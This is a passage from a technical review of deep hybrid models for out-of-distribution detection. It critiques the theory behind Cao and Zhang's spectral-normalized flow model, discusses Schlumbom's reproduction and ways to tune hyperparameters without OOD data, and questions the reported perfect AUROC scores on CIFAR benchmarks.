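These steps are sound, but they only guarantee that V is near 1 if L^m is near 1, and L^m grows exponentially with m. Cao and Zhang's example has ten blocks with β = 0.1, which guarantees L = 0.9^(−10) = 2.87. Even on a three-dimensional surface, V could be as high as 2.87^3 ≈ 24.

They consider this too pessimistic, because all ten blocks would have to reach their maximum stretch at the same point. They assume instead that the stretch factors of the blocks are independent and uniformly distributed between 1/(1 + β) and 1 + β. The expected value of V is then

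[(1 + β + 1/(1 + β)) / 2]^(m·d)

In three dimensions this gives the factor of about 1.14 that they report. The same formula gives much larger values in higher dimensions:

| Dimensions m | Expected V | Guaranteed upper limit on V |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.14 | 24 |
| 25 | 3.1 | e^26 |
| 640 | e^29 | e^674 |

Cao and Zhang call this proof informal in the *Deep Hybrid Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection Supplementary Material*, and the expected value is probably the wrong quantity to use. p(h) can rank images differently from p(x) only if V varies between images, so the rankings would be the same if V were e^29 for every image. Under their assumptions, with stretch factors drawn separately for every image and direction, the standard deviation of log V in 640 dimensions is 4.4 nats. If each block stretches all directions of an image alike, it is about 111 nats. For comparison, the middle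 half of the CIFAR-10 test images in Schlumbom's trained model covers a range of only 3.7 nats in log p(h).

### Which dimension counts

In the theorem, m is both the dimension of the image surface and the number of features, but these numbers differ in the image model. If h is the averaged vector, it has 640 entries, while the surface of natural images may have far fewer dimensions.

If the images have only 25 dimensions (m = 25), the expected factor is only about 3, but the features lie on a 25-dimensional surface inside the 640-dimensional feature space. The equation p(x) = p(h) · V(x) then relates densities per unit of 25-dimensional volume, while the flow computes density per unit of 640-dimensional volume. That density has no upper limit on such a thin surface. If the images instead fill 640 dimensions, the flow computes the right kind of density, but the guarantee on V is nearly useless.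 So p(x) ≈ p(h) doesn't follow for either value of m.

OOD images may lie off the surface, and the theorem does not rule out that their features fall among those of ID images. A continuous map from 3,072 pixel values to 640 features must give some different images the same features, so the encoder can be bi-Lipschitz only on a smaller set of images. Schlumbom cites a related 2021 argument by Smith and colleagues that a network must preserve dimension to preserve distance.

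### A bound of 6 where the proof needs 1

The proof requires β < 1, but this condition is weak even when it holds. With β = 0.95, ten blocks could shrink a distance by a factor of 20^10, or about 10^13.

For the Wide ResNet, Cao and Zhang set the spectral bound c to 6. Each block of this network contains two convolutions, so the convolutions alone can make g stretch distances by a factor of up to 36. The lower limit 1 − β is then negative and guarantees nothing. Even a block with β = 1 can map every input to zero by learning g(x) = −x. The proof also covers only blocks of the form x + g(x), so it excludes the first convolution and the final averaging over the image.

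They justify the looser value by saying that a single step of power iteration estimates the largest singular value well for fully connected layers but greatly overestimates it for convolutions, so an estimate of 6 could correspond to a true value below 1. They report no measured values to support this, and I would expect the opposite error in general, because power iteration with unit vectors approaches the largest singular value of a matrix from below.

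Their language model has a stricter bound of 0.95, but they apply it only to the dense layer that processes the classification token after the main network. So neither model meets the premise throughout its encoder.

Cao and Zhang's experimental argument for the bound is that results became unstable without it, with some runs reaching a perfect score and others falling below 0.9. Spectral normalization may well stabilise training, but it could do so without preserving volumes, for example by limiting how much the features change when the image changes slightly.

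They also warn against preserving volumes too well. They argue that a strictly volume-preserving residual network would be little more than a rotation or the identity, and would keep the distances between pixel values, which are a poor measure of content. Strict preservation would also cause a problem they don't discuss, because if p(h) equalled p(x), the flow would again be estimating the density of the pixels, and flows on pixels assign higher density to SVHN than to CIFAR-10. The deep hybrid model can avoid that failure only to the extent that the two densities differ.

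Their compromise is to preserve volumes just well enough to drop V safely. If ID images are ten times as probable as OOD images and V stays between 1/2 and 2, dropping V can change the ratio by at most a factor of four, so ID images still rank higher. By the same reasoning, guaranteeing the ranking in 640 dimensions would require a gap of more than 1,300 nats. In Schlumbom's model, the gap between typical CIFAR-10 and SVHN images was about 20 nats.

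### Moons and rings

Schlumbom tested the approximation on two-dimensional data, where he could check it numerically. He used the two-moons dataset, whose points form two interlocking crescents, one per class. His encoder had six residual blocks and two output features. He laid a grid over the input plane, computed p(h) at every grid point, and added up density times cell area. If p(h) were the density of x, the total would be 1. It was about 0.4, although it varied widely during training and between configurations. The same sum over the feature space stayed at about 1, so the flow itself was working properly.

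For a one-to-one encoder, this total equals the average of 1/V over the flow's distribution, so a value of 0.4 means that the encoder mostly expanded areas. The expansion was also uneven. The average log density was −3.06 on the upper crescent and −2.45 on the lower one, which is a factor of 1.8 in density.

Lowering c to 0.2 brought the total to 0.995 but reduced accuracy from 1.0 to 0.91. Even a total of 1 would not prove that the encoder preserves volumes, since expansion in one place can offset contraction in another.

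The conflict with accuracy was worse on five concentric rings, each a separate class. At c = 0.9, the model classified well but concentrated its density on the centre ring. At c = 0.1, the total was close to 1, but accuracy fell to 0.20, the chance level for five classes. Schlumbom points out that a user would not notice the distorted densities during training, because they affect neither the accuracy nor the flow's loss.

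### A penalty on uneven class densities

Since a strict bound ruins the classifier, Schlumbom tried to correct the densities directly. He reasons that the classes of a balanced dataset should have roughly equal densities, and changes the flow's loss to

−P_batch + (P_max − P_min)

where P_batch is the average log density of the training batch, and P_max and P_min are the highest and lowest averages of any class in it. On the rings, the penalty nearly removed the gap between the classes at a small cost in accuracy:

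| Model | Bound c | Accuracy | P_max − P_min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.9 | 0.94 | 2.69 |
| Standard | 0.1 | 0.20 | 1.73 |
| With penalty | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.19 |

Equal class densities may not be correct, however. A class with more varied images spreads its probability over a larger volume, so its density is lower even if all classes have the same number of images. The rings may be an example. If they are equally wide and contain equally many points, and the outermost has five times the radius of the innermost, the true gap in log density is ln 5 ≈ 1.6. That is close to the 1.73 at c = 0.1, so the penalised model would be less faithful to the input density. Schlumbom describes the penalty as a regulariser that does not force the total to 1.

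It reduced the gap only from 0.26 to 0.22 on the striped images. On CIFAR-10, the gap fell from 3.86 to 0.42, but the effect on detection was mixed. The table gives AUROCs for all the image datasets he tested. He trained the stink bug models on photographs of four species found in New Zealand and used two potential pest species as near-OOD data.

| ID data | OOD data | Standard | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
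| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.906 | 0.879 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.974 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.707 | 0.709 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.623 | 0.729 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.933 | 0.875 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.927 | 0.867 |
| Stink bugs | Pest species | 0.603 | 0.472 |
| Stink bugs | CIFAR-100 | 0.753 | 0.784 |
| Stink bugs | SVHN | 0.904 | 0.921 |

Schlumbom attributes the CIFAR-10 results to the penalty flattening the density peaks and spreading the features of each class more evenly. This narrows the range of ID densities, which helps against SVHN, but it also raises the density just outside the classes, where near-OOD images tend to fall. The log densities fit this explanation. For the middle half of the CIFAR-100 images, they rose from between −624 and −613 to between −613 and −606, while those of the CIFAR-10 images stayed at around −604. But the explanation doesn't cover why the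 penalty worsened detection in both tests with SVHN as the ID data, where the OOD images look nothing like the training images.

With 100 classes, the penalty may not measure what it is meant to. In a random batch of 128 images, about 28% of the classes are missing, and most of the others have only one or two images. P_max and P_min then mostly reflect single unusual images.

### Whether detection needs the input density at all

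Judging p(h) by how close it is to p(x) assumes that p(x) would be a good score. Le Lan and Dinh (2021) reject that assumption in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. They propose that, with unlimited data and model capacity, a detector's output should not depend on which invertible encoding of the input it receives, since every such encoding contains the same information. A perfect classifier meets this requirement, but a density threshold does not, because changing the coordinates changes the density.

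Suppose a pixel's brightness x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere. If a camera stores z = √x instead, the density of z is 2z. A dark pixel with x = 0.01 then has a density of 0.2, and a bright one with x = 0.81 has a density of 1.8. A threshold of 0.5 flags the dark pixel under the second encoding but not the first.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that such changes can be almost arbitrary. For nearly any score assigned to the points, some invertible change of a single coordinate makes the density equal to that score. Even with the overall distribution held fixed, an invertible map in two or more dimensions can swap the densities of any two points, one ID and one OOD. A flow could therefore fit the features perfectly and still give a fox a higher density than a typical dog.

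They also construct an image in which low density does not match what looks unusual to a viewer. Nearly all its pixels are shades of black, spread over a range of colours, and about one in a thousand is pure white. The white pixels are rare but fall within a tiny range of colours, so their density is about the same as that of the black ones. The pixels with the lowest density are a dark grey that a viewer would hardly notice.

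Pixel values are themselves one arbitrary encoding, which weakens Cao and Zhang's objection to OpenHybrid. Using p(h) in place of p(x) is not a mistake in itself. But p(h) may still be an unreliable score, since Le Lan and Dinh's argument applies equally to low-dimensional features that contain only relevant information. Their constructions show that density can be a bad score in some coordinates, but not that a trained classifier produces such coordinates. Flows work much better on features than on pixels, which suggests that the classifier's coordinates are often useful.

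The volume factor still matters in joint training, because without it the model can lower the density loss by shrinking the features. Schlumbom calls the approximation p(x) ≈ p(h) crucial for a similar reason.

Schlumbom takes a less demanding goal from earlier work on uncertainty, which is that an encoder's features should always change when the input changes, but not too abruptly. This would keep the features of OOD images from merging with those of ID images without requiring equal volumes. To measure the first property, he added random changes to test images and recorded how far the features moved. Among the versions he compared, the features moved most in the one that divides each feature vector by its largest absolute entry, and he attributes that version's better detection to this.

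Le Lan and Dinh suggest using the density ratio p(h)/q(h) instead, where q is a background distribution. A one-to-one encoder leaves this ratio unchanged because the change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. The designer then has to choose q, which amounts to guessing how OOD inputs are distributed. Thresholding p(h) alone also relies on a guess, that q is uniform, and an encoder that changes the coordinates changes which background distribution is uniform.

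## Setting the hyperparameters without OOD data

The theory behind spectral normalization gives no usable value for the bound c, so anyone who trains a deep hybrid model has to find c, the density weight λ and several other settings by experiment. Choosing the settings with the best AUROC on some OOD dataset is a problem because a user rarely has the OOD inputs that will matter in practice, and a researcher who tunes on the test set reports an inflated result.

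Part of the inflation is luck. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, with a true AUROC of 0.88, and results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of the 20 will score about 0.90 on average, but rerunning that setting will tend to give about 0.88.

The other part is a real improvement that doesn't carry over to other data. In Schlumbom's experiments, the best λ for detecting SVHN was higher than for CIFAR-100, so tuning on one gives a worse detector for the other. Cao and Zhang object to tuning on OOD examples for this reason, and Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, avoid OOD data altogether so that the researcher's choice of examples can't bias the detector.

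Most of the measurements come from Schlumbom, who chose his settings mainly by their AUROC on CIFAR-100. The large differences he found are still informative, but small ones may be noise, and his best AUROC of 0.906 is probably a little optimistic for new near-OOD data. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for models trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs.

A sensible order is to choose the optimizers first, then the feature preprocessing, then c and λ, and to run full-length training last. The earlier choices change the scale of the features or how fast the flow learns, so a λ tuned before they are made may no longer be right.

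### Optimizers

The encoder, the flow and the linear layer can each have their own optimizer. Schlumbom compared four combinations:

| Encoder | Flow | Linear layer | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | Adam | SGD | 0.906 | 0.974 |
| SGD | SGD | SGD | 0.515 | 0.540 |
| Adam | Adam | SGD | 0.412 | 0.252 |
| Adam | Adam | Adam | 0.226 | 0.070 |

The first combination is the one to start from. Its SGD optimizer uses momentum of 0.9, weight decay of 0.0005 and a learning rate of 0.05, which is multiplied by 0.2 after 60, 120 and 160 epochs. The flow is trained using Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001.

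Training the encoder with Adam also lowers accuracy on held-out ID images, so the user can notice the problem without OOD data. Training everything with SGD is more dangerous, because accuracy stays the same while detection falls to chance.

That second result may be due more to λ than to SGD. Schlumbom's usual λ for CIFAR-10 is 0.000375. λ multiplies the flow's gradient, so under SGD a learning rate of 0.05 acts on the flow like one of about 0.00002. He doesn't report raising the flow's learning rate to compensate. However, Adam also did better when he trained a flow alone, without λ, on points from two Gaussian clusters. Both optimizers reached almost the same average log density, but the average error at individual points was 0.087 with Adam and 0.236 with SGD. SGD also produced invalid numbers when the learning rate was too high.

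If the log density on held-out ID images barely changes after the encoder has settled, the flow may not be learning.

### Feature preprocessing

Schlumbom's default applies batch normalization to the encoder's output, leaves out the ReLU that normally follows, averages over the image, and divides each feature vector by its largest absolute entry. Changing one or two of these steps had large effects:

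| Preprocessing | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.906 | 0.974 |
| With ReLU | 0.828 | 0.420 |
| Without batch normalization | 0.883 | 0.978 |
| With activation normalization in the flow | 0.749 | 0.846 |
| Activation normalization instead of batch normalization | 0.768 | 0.808 |
| With logit transform | 0.754 | 0.955 |

Batch normalization helps only slightly, and only on CIFAR-100. The ReLU makes detection much worse but barely changes ID accuracy, so checking ID accuracy would not reveal the problem. Schlumbom concludes that the ReLU makes the features of OOD images overlap more with those of ID images.

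The logit transform needs inputs between 0 and 1, so he first subtracted each vector's smallest entry and divided by the range of its entries. Every vector then has an entry at 0 and another at 1, where the logit function is steepest. Small differences between features near 0 or 1 become large differences in the flow's input, which may be why the transform hurts.

Activation normalization is the learned shift and scale around each block of OpenHybrid's flow. Their initial values give every feature in the first batch mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training then adjusts them like other weights. Activation normalization clearly helped a small flow fit a single off-centre Gaussian, so it is surprising that it harms the hybrid model. One possible reason is that it lets the flow fit the scale of the features immediately, so the encoder can lower the loss more by shrinking them. If so, activation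 normalization needs a lower λ, and comparing models with and without it at the same λ is unfair.

A flow that fits the scale of the features needs a log-determinant of around 1,000 even without a collapse, so with activation normalization a value that high can appear at the start of a healthy run.

### Which norm to divide by

The largest effect of all came from the final division:

| Each feature vector divided by | Accuracy | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, SVHN |
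|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.65% | 0.208 | 0.088 |
| Sum of absolute entries (l1 norm) | 94.42% | 0.818 | 0.920 |
| Euclidean length (l2 norm) | 94.90% | 0.727 | 0.874 |
| Largest absolute entry (l∞ norm) | 95.06% | 0.906 | 0.974 |

A user who chose by accuracy would pick the first row, which is by far the worst detector.

The division changes the density, and Schlumbom tries to account for this by adding log s to the log density, where s is the norm. The change-of-variables formula gives a different correction. If h′ = h/s for a fixed s, each of the m features contributes its own factor of 1/s to the determinant, so

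log p(h) = log p(h′) − m · log s

For m = 640 and s = 2, the correction should be −444 nats, but the thesis adds 0.69.

The formula above is valid only when s is the same for every image. Here s depends on h, and all vectors that point in the same direction map to the same h′, so the Jacobian has a singular value of zero. Its log-determinant is therefore minus infinity, and no finite correction exists. The same is true of the rescaling before the logit transform.

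The simplest solution is to treat h′ as the features and leave out the correction, −m · log s, which would do harm. With it, a 1% difference in s between two images would shift their scores by 6.4 nats relative to each other, more than the 3.7 nats spanned by the middle half of the CIFAR-10 test images. During training, the term would also push the encoder to shrink s without limit, which the division was meant to prevent.

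The misplaced log s may explain some of the detection results. In the default model, feature values had a standard deviation of 0.2041 before the flow and 0.2037 after it, so the flow hardly rescaled them, although its base Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1. If the flow did little else to the features, its log density would be close to −588 − ‖h′‖²/2, or about −601 for a typical image. The middle half of the CIFAR-10 test images actually scored between −607 and −603.

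A score like this mostly measures the length of the vector. Without division, it favours short vectors, and the AUROC of 0.088 would mean that SVHN images usually have shorter vectors than CIFAR-10 images. After division by the l1 or l2 norm, ‖h′‖²/2 can't exceed 0.5, so the added log s may dominate. That term favours images whose vectors were long before the division. Reversing the ranking of the undivided model would give AUROCs of 0.792 on CIFAR-100 and 0.912 on SVHN, close to the l1 model's 0.818 and 0.920.

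With the l∞ norm, ‖h′‖² can vary much more. It is small when a few features dominate and large when many features are about equally active. ID images may simply have more concentrated features than OOD images. This is a guess from summary figures of separately trained models, but it can easily be tested by recomputing the AUROC first without log s, and then with −‖h′‖² as the score and no flow. A user without OOD data can at least check how closely log p(h′) follows −‖h′‖² on held-out ID images. If the two are almost perfectly correlated, the flow is contributing very little.

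### The spectral bound

Cao and Zhang choose c using an earlier method. They try 0.95, 1, 2 and so on, and keep the smallest value at which the classifier is still competitive. For images, this value was 6.

Schlumbom found that accuracy fell rapidly below c = 2. Following the recipe would therefore mean choosing c = 2, but both AUROCs had already begun to drop there. Values of 2.5 and 3 worked better, and he chose 3 because results at 2.5 varied more between runs.

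The spread of the features was a better guide than accuracy. Their standard deviation on the ID test set fell sharply when c was below 3, roughly as the AUROCs did, so he recommends the smallest c that doesn't reduce it. Applying this rule needs no OOD data, but he found it by comparing several measures with the AUROCs on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, so it could fail on a different dataset. For the stink bug photographs, he used c = 2 after looking at both accuracy and AUROC.

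Large values of the spectral normalization bound c may have no effect. The flow's log-determinant was negative up to c = 1, then jumped and settled at about 1.47 from c = 4 upwards. It was also about 1.47 without spectral normalization, which suggests that a bound of 4 or more rarely changes the weights. If so, Cao and Zhang's bound of 6 would do almost nothing in the rebuilt model, although they credit it with making detection perfect and stable. They report instability without the bound, but Schlumbom did not see it.

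A drop in feature spread suggests that c is too low, and results identical to those of an unconstrained encoder suggest that it is too high to have any effect.

### Finding the density weight

Cao and Zhang recommend a binary search between 0 and 1 for the largest λ that does not reduce accuracy. The search gave 0.06 for images and 0.000006 for text, a factor of 10,000 apart, so a published value is a poor starting point for a different model.

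Their rule depends on accuracy reacting to λ before OOD detection does. Their plots of accuracy and AUROC on the OOD test sets support this, since accuracy is the more sensitive of the two. But Schlumbom found that detection failed at a λ of about 0.0036, before accuracy dropped, so a search by accuracy would stop in the range where the features have already collapsed.

He looked for other signals that need only ID data:

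| Signal | At the threshold on CIFAR-10 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Hardly changes | Drops only at larger λ |
| Log-determinant | Jumps from about 0 to over 1,000 | Changed only slightly on the striped images |
| Total validation loss | Reaches its maximum | Doesn't rank the settings below the threshold |
| Feature values | Begin to concentrate | Overall spread can rise just above the threshold |

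Most of the peak in validation loss, the second-last signal, follows from the flow's loss and its weight λ, although a high validation loss normally means a bad model. Below the threshold, the flow's loss stays at about 604 nats, so its weighted contribution grows from 0.23 at λ = 0.000375 to 2.2 at λ = 0.0036. Just above the threshold, the log-determinant rises to 1,113. If the flow's outputs then match its base Gaussian, the log density is about −908 + 1,113 = 205, and the weighted loss drops to about −0.75.

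The peak thus marks where the flow's loss suddenly falls, and is weak evidence of how well the model detects OOD images. Schlumbom instead suggests that the two losses are well balanced at the peak. He also reports that the classification loss follows the same pattern, which doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

The standard deviation of each feature across images, averaged over features, is a better measure of feature spread than a single standard deviation over all entries, which can hide a collapse.

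To save compute, Schlumbom located the threshold with pilot runs of 40 epochs, multiplying the encoder's learning rate by 0.2 after 25 and 35 epochs. He first tried powers of ten and then bisected the interval in which the behaviour changed. On the stink bugs, he used 60 epochs because the classifier learned more slowly. Runs with powers of ten from 0.1 down to 0.00001 showed that the threshold was between 0.001 and 0.01, and two more runs narrowed this to between 0.0025 and 0.005.

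However, the pilots do not determine the best λ for a full run, because no fixed fraction of the threshold works for all three training sets. On CIFAR-10, the final value of 0.000375 was about a tenth of the threshold. On the stink bugs, it was 0.001, between a fifth and two fifths of the threshold. When the model was trained on CIFAR-100, the usable range was narrow, since 0.000375 was too low for the flow to learn the features and the model collapsed above 0.001.

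Choosing λ is the least satisfactory step without OOD data. The log-determinant and the validation loss can rule out a λ that is too high, but neither shows whether 0.0003 or 0.003 is better. Schlumbom made that choice with full-length runs, and on the stink bugs he preferred 0.001 to 0.0025 because it gave slightly better and less variable near-OOD detection.

A user can imitate OOD data by holding out some of the training classes. For example, they can train on eight CIFAR-10 classes and use the other two as a near-OOD validation set. The extra runs take time, and the best λ for eight classes may not be the best for ten, but the OOD test set isn't used for tuning.

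A rough starting value for λ is 1/d, where d is the number of features. *FlowCon* (2024), which trains a flow on classifier features with a contrastive loss that separates the classes, credits this choice to Nalisnick and colleagues. With 640 features, λ is 0.0016, which is below the threshold on CIFAR-10 and on the stink bugs but above it on CIFAR-100. *FlowCon* itself uses 0.07. It tested values from 0.05 to 1 on CIFAR-100, and results worsened as λ grew, so even smaller values might have worked better. These tests also used far-OOD data, so λ was again tuned on the kind of data that should not be used before testing.

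### Final runs

The final model needs the full 200 epochs even if its accuracy has stopped improving. On the stink bug data, the classifier had effectively converged after 140 epochs, but training for 200 still improved detection slightly. With SVHN as the training data, extending training from 160 to 200 epochs also helped, probably because the flow had more time to fit the features.

The log-determinant and the per-feature spread are worth plotting throughout training, since a λ that was safe for 40 epochs may not be safe for 200. A sudden change in either is a reason to stop the run and lower λ. Several random seeds are also necessary, because Schlumbom and Frank describe the model as highly sensitive to the balance between its two losses, and one good run could be an exception. Reporting the average over the seeds avoids picking a run that did well by chance.

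### A tuning budget

Suppose a user tries four values of c. For each, ten pilots of 40 epochs locate the λ threshold, and four runs of 200 epochs compare values of λ below it:

4 · (10 · 40 + 4 · 200) = 4,800 epochs

The search takes 4,800 epochs, 24 times the 200 that an ordinary classifier with known settings needs. Each epoch is also slower. At the 2.43 milliseconds per training image that Cao and Zhang measured, 4,800 epochs on 50,000 images take 162 hours, or almost seven days. The ordinary classifier takes 1.39 milliseconds per image and finishes in about four hours, so the search takes 42 times as long.

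This budget assumes that the optimizers and preprocessing described above also suit the new dataset. Testing each of the eleven alternatives in the three tables once would add 2,200 epochs. The budget also assumes that the λ search must restart for every c. That is plausible, because lowering c from 3 to 0.95 reduced the features' standard deviation to about a fifth, but nobody has measured how much the threshold changes with c.

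The search could use fewer epochs. If four of the ten pilots test powers of ten, the other six can bisect a tenfold interval on a logarithmic scale and locate the threshold to within about 4%. The best λ may be several times lower than the threshold, so three bisections, which locate the threshold to within about a third, are probably enough. Dropping the other three pilots saves 480 epochs. Keeping c at 3 and searching only over λ saves much more, reducing the original budget to 1,200 epochs.

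Most of this search is needed because the density loss changes the encoder. A post-hoc flow needs no λ to weight the density loss against the classification loss, and Cook and colleagues train theirs for a single epoch on top of a trained classifier.

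## Claimed and reproduced detection results

Cao and Zhang claim that their detector never mistakes an OOD input for an ID one. They report an AUROC of 1.000 in every test and argue that any result below 100% gives no safety guarantee. Schlumbom and Frank could not reproduce these scores, and their results indicate that a perfect score is impossible on the CIFAR-10 benchmark. Their rebuilt model still detected OOD images fairly well.

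### Twelve perfect scores

Cao and Zhang trained Wide ResNet-28-10 separately on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each model, the OOD data were SVHN and the other CIFAR dataset. For a test on text, they fine-tuned the language model XLNet on CLINC150, a dataset of user queries sorted by intent. The OOD data there were queries that match none of the intents. Each figure is an average over ten random seeds.

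They compared the model with a plain classifier and three stronger methods. Deep Ensembles combines ten independently trained networks. DUQ replaces the softmax layer with a kernel that measures the distance between an image's features and each class. SNGP puts a Gaussian process, which is designed to be less certain far from the training data, on top of a spectrally normalized network. Two further versions add only spectral normalization or only the flow to the plain classifier. The table gives AUROCs, with the training data named first:

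| Method | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, SVHN | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 0.868 | 0.923 | 0.806 | 0.862 | 0.975 |
| Deep Ensembles | 0.921 | 0.980 | 0.854 | 0.919 | 0.990 |
| DUQ | 0.908 | 0.972 | 0.839 | 0.897 | 0.974 |
| SNGP | 0.916 | 0.978 | 0.863 | 0.928 | 0.989 |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.872 | 0.956 | 0.811 | 0.886 | 0.976 |
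| Flow only | 0.951 | 0.998 | 0.945 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| Deep hybrid model | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, spectral normalization alone raises the plain classifier's AUROC by 0.004. The flow alone raises it by 0.083, and adding spectral normalization to the flow raises it by a further 0.049. But in the rebuilt model, a spectral normalization bound as loose as the original's appeared to have no effect.

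*Deep Hybrid Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection Supplementary Material* adds seven more tests, also with scores of 1.000. Three use other OOD datasets (TinyImageNet, LSUN and iSUN), and four repeat the CIFAR experiments with a smaller network, ResNet-18. Some baselines improved with ResNet-18, although Cao and Zhang write that all of them got much worse. With CIFAR-100 as training data and SVHN as OOD data, the plain classifier rose from 0.862 to 0.896 and the ensemble from 0.919 to 0.932.

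The supplement also says that a larger weight decay for the flow "leads to better OoD detection performance". Finding this out would have required looking at OOD results, although the paper argues for choosing hyperparameters without OOD data. Tuning one weight decay can hardly explain twelve perfect scores, but it may have given the deep hybrid model an advantage over the baselines.

### The rebuilt model

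In his thesis, Schlumbom reports that the density score of the best configuration trained on CIFAR-10 reaches an AUROC of 0.906 on CIFAR-100 and 0.974 on SVHN. The highest softmax probability of the same network reaches 0.864 and 0.947. The density score therefore wrongly orders about 31% fewer pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution images on CIFAR-100, and about half as many on SVHN.

Both scores come from one network, so different features can't explain the gain. But part of the gain may come from the length of the feature vector rather than anything the flow learned, and nobody has checked this. The comparison also doesn't show that joint training is necessary, because a flow fitted to an ordinary classifier's features might do just as well.

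The two groups' classifiers perform almost equally well on CIFAR-100. Cao and Zhang's plain classifier, scored by its largest logit, has an AUROC of 0.868, and Schlumbom's softmax score has 0.864. The results differ more with the flow, where Cao and Zhang reach 0.951 even without spectral normalization, well above Schlumbom's best result.

On CIFAR-100, the rebuilt model scores slightly below Cao and Zhang's results for DUQ, SNGP and Deep Ensembles. On SVHN, it falls between DUQ and SNGP. The gaps are at most 0.015, and the runs are not directly comparable. Cao and Zhang ran the baselines with their own training setup and averaged over ten seeds, while Schlumbom chose his configuration mainly by its AUROC on CIFAR-100 and gives no spread for the final figure. The rebuilt model can reasonably be called competitive with these methods, but there is no evidence that it is better.

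A difference in units could explain why Cao and Zhang's density weight, λ = 0.06, failed in the rebuilt model. If they measured the flow's loss in bits per feature, as OpenHybrid did, their 0.06 corresponds to

0.06 / (640 · ln 2) ≈ 0.00014

on Schlumbom's scale. That is far below his collapse threshold of about 0.0036 and not far from his final value of 0.000375. But it would explain only why 0.06 failed. Schlumbom's search covered such small weights too and found nothing close to a perfect score.

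The cause of the perfect scores is still unknown. Artificial borders around the OOD test images might account for the image results, but not for the perfect score on text, which has no borders.

### Images that fit both datasets

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are samples from the same collection of 80 million small photographs. They have no classes in common, but some CIFAR-10 images belong to CIFAR-100 classes. Schlumbom cites a 2021 study by Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan that found a fox labelled "cat", a kangaroo labelled "deer" and a tractor labelled "truck" in the CIFAR-10 test set. The CIFAR-10 truck class also includes some pickup trucks, which are a CIFAR-100 class, even though the dataset's creator meant to exclude them.

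Other images have defensible labels but are hard to tell apart at 32 × 32 pixels. A CIFAR-10 truck can look like a CIFAR-100 streetcar, and a cat can look like an otter.

Schlumbom looked for the CIFAR-10 test images whose features lay closest to those of an OOD image. The five closest pairs were all vehicles:

| Label in CIFAR-10 | Label in CIFAR-100 | Distance between features | Log density, CIFAR-10 image | Log density, CIFAR-100 image |
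|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Bus | 0 | −604.09 | −604.09 |
| Truck | Pickup truck | 0.578 | −601.96 | −601.70 |
| Truck | Bus | 0.578 | −602.68 | −602.91 |
| Truck | Bus | 0.580 | −601.91 | −602.80 |
| Car | Pickup truck | 0.591 | −602.23 | −602.36 |

The first pair is the same photograph of a van, which appears in both test sets. A detector that always gives the same image the same score cannot rank one copy above the other, so it cannot reach an AUROC of exactly 1.

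An AUROC printed as 1.000 can be as low as 0.9995 before rounding. Each test set has 10,000 images, which makes 100 million pairs of one CIFAR-10 image and one CIFAR-100 image, so up to 50,000 pairs can be in the wrong order. A CIFAR-100 image that scores like a typical CIFAR-10 image is ranked above about 5,000 of the CIFAR-10 images, so ten such images are enough to reach that limit.

The CIFAR-100 test set contains 100 pickup trucks, 100 buses and 100 streetcars. To score 1.000, a detector would have to give nearly all of them lower densities than nearly all CIFAR-10 trucks and cars, and nearly all CIFAR-100 otters lower densities than nearly all CIFAR-10 cats. Cao and Zhang's average over ten seeds would require this in almost every run. A few wrong labels would not rule out such a result, but the much larger number of ambiguous images makes it very implausible.

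However, the overlap alone doesn't explain the rebuilt model's AUROC of 0.906. If all 300 of those vehicles scored like typical CIFAR-10 images and the detector ranked everything else perfectly, the AUROC would still be 0.985. Most of the rebuilt model's errors must therefore involve images outside these three classes or CIFAR-10 images with unusually low densities.

### Ranking without separation

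AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every ID image had a confidence of 0.999 and every OOD image 0.998, the AUROC would be 1, although the confidences would look almost identical to a user. The rebuilt model's softmax scores are a milder case, with confidence above 0.97 for 95% of the CIFAR-10 images and half of the CIFAR-100 images. When Schlumbom plotted the features in two dimensions, images far outside the clusters of the training classes still had high confidence.

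He measures separation with the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund proposed in 2023. The AUTC combines two error rates, the share of OOD images that score above a threshold and the share of ID images that score below it. It averages each rate over all thresholds in the range of the scores, then takes the mean of the two averages, so a lower AUTC means better separation.

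If the scores run from 0 to 1, the first rate averages to the mean OOD score, and the second to 1 minus the mean ID score. So

AUTC = (1 − (mean ID score − mean OOD score)) / 2

A detector that gives every ID image a score of 1 and every OOD image a score of 0 has an AUTC of 0. If the scores are 0.999 for ID images and 0.998 for OOD images, the AUTC is 0.4995, almost the same as the 0.5 of a detector whose average score is equal for both groups.

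The next table also gives the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), with ID images as the positives:

| OOD data | Score | AUROC | AUPR | AUTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Flow density | 0.906 | 0.915 | 0.368 |
| CIFAR-100 | Softmax | 0.864 | 0.876 | 0.432 |
| SVHN | Flow density | 0.974 | 0.960 | 0.272 |
| SVHN | Softmax | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.376 |

By the formula, the average density scores of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images differ by 26% of the score range, compared with 14% for softmax confidence. Schlumbom sees this as a much cleaner separation than the AUROCs indicate.

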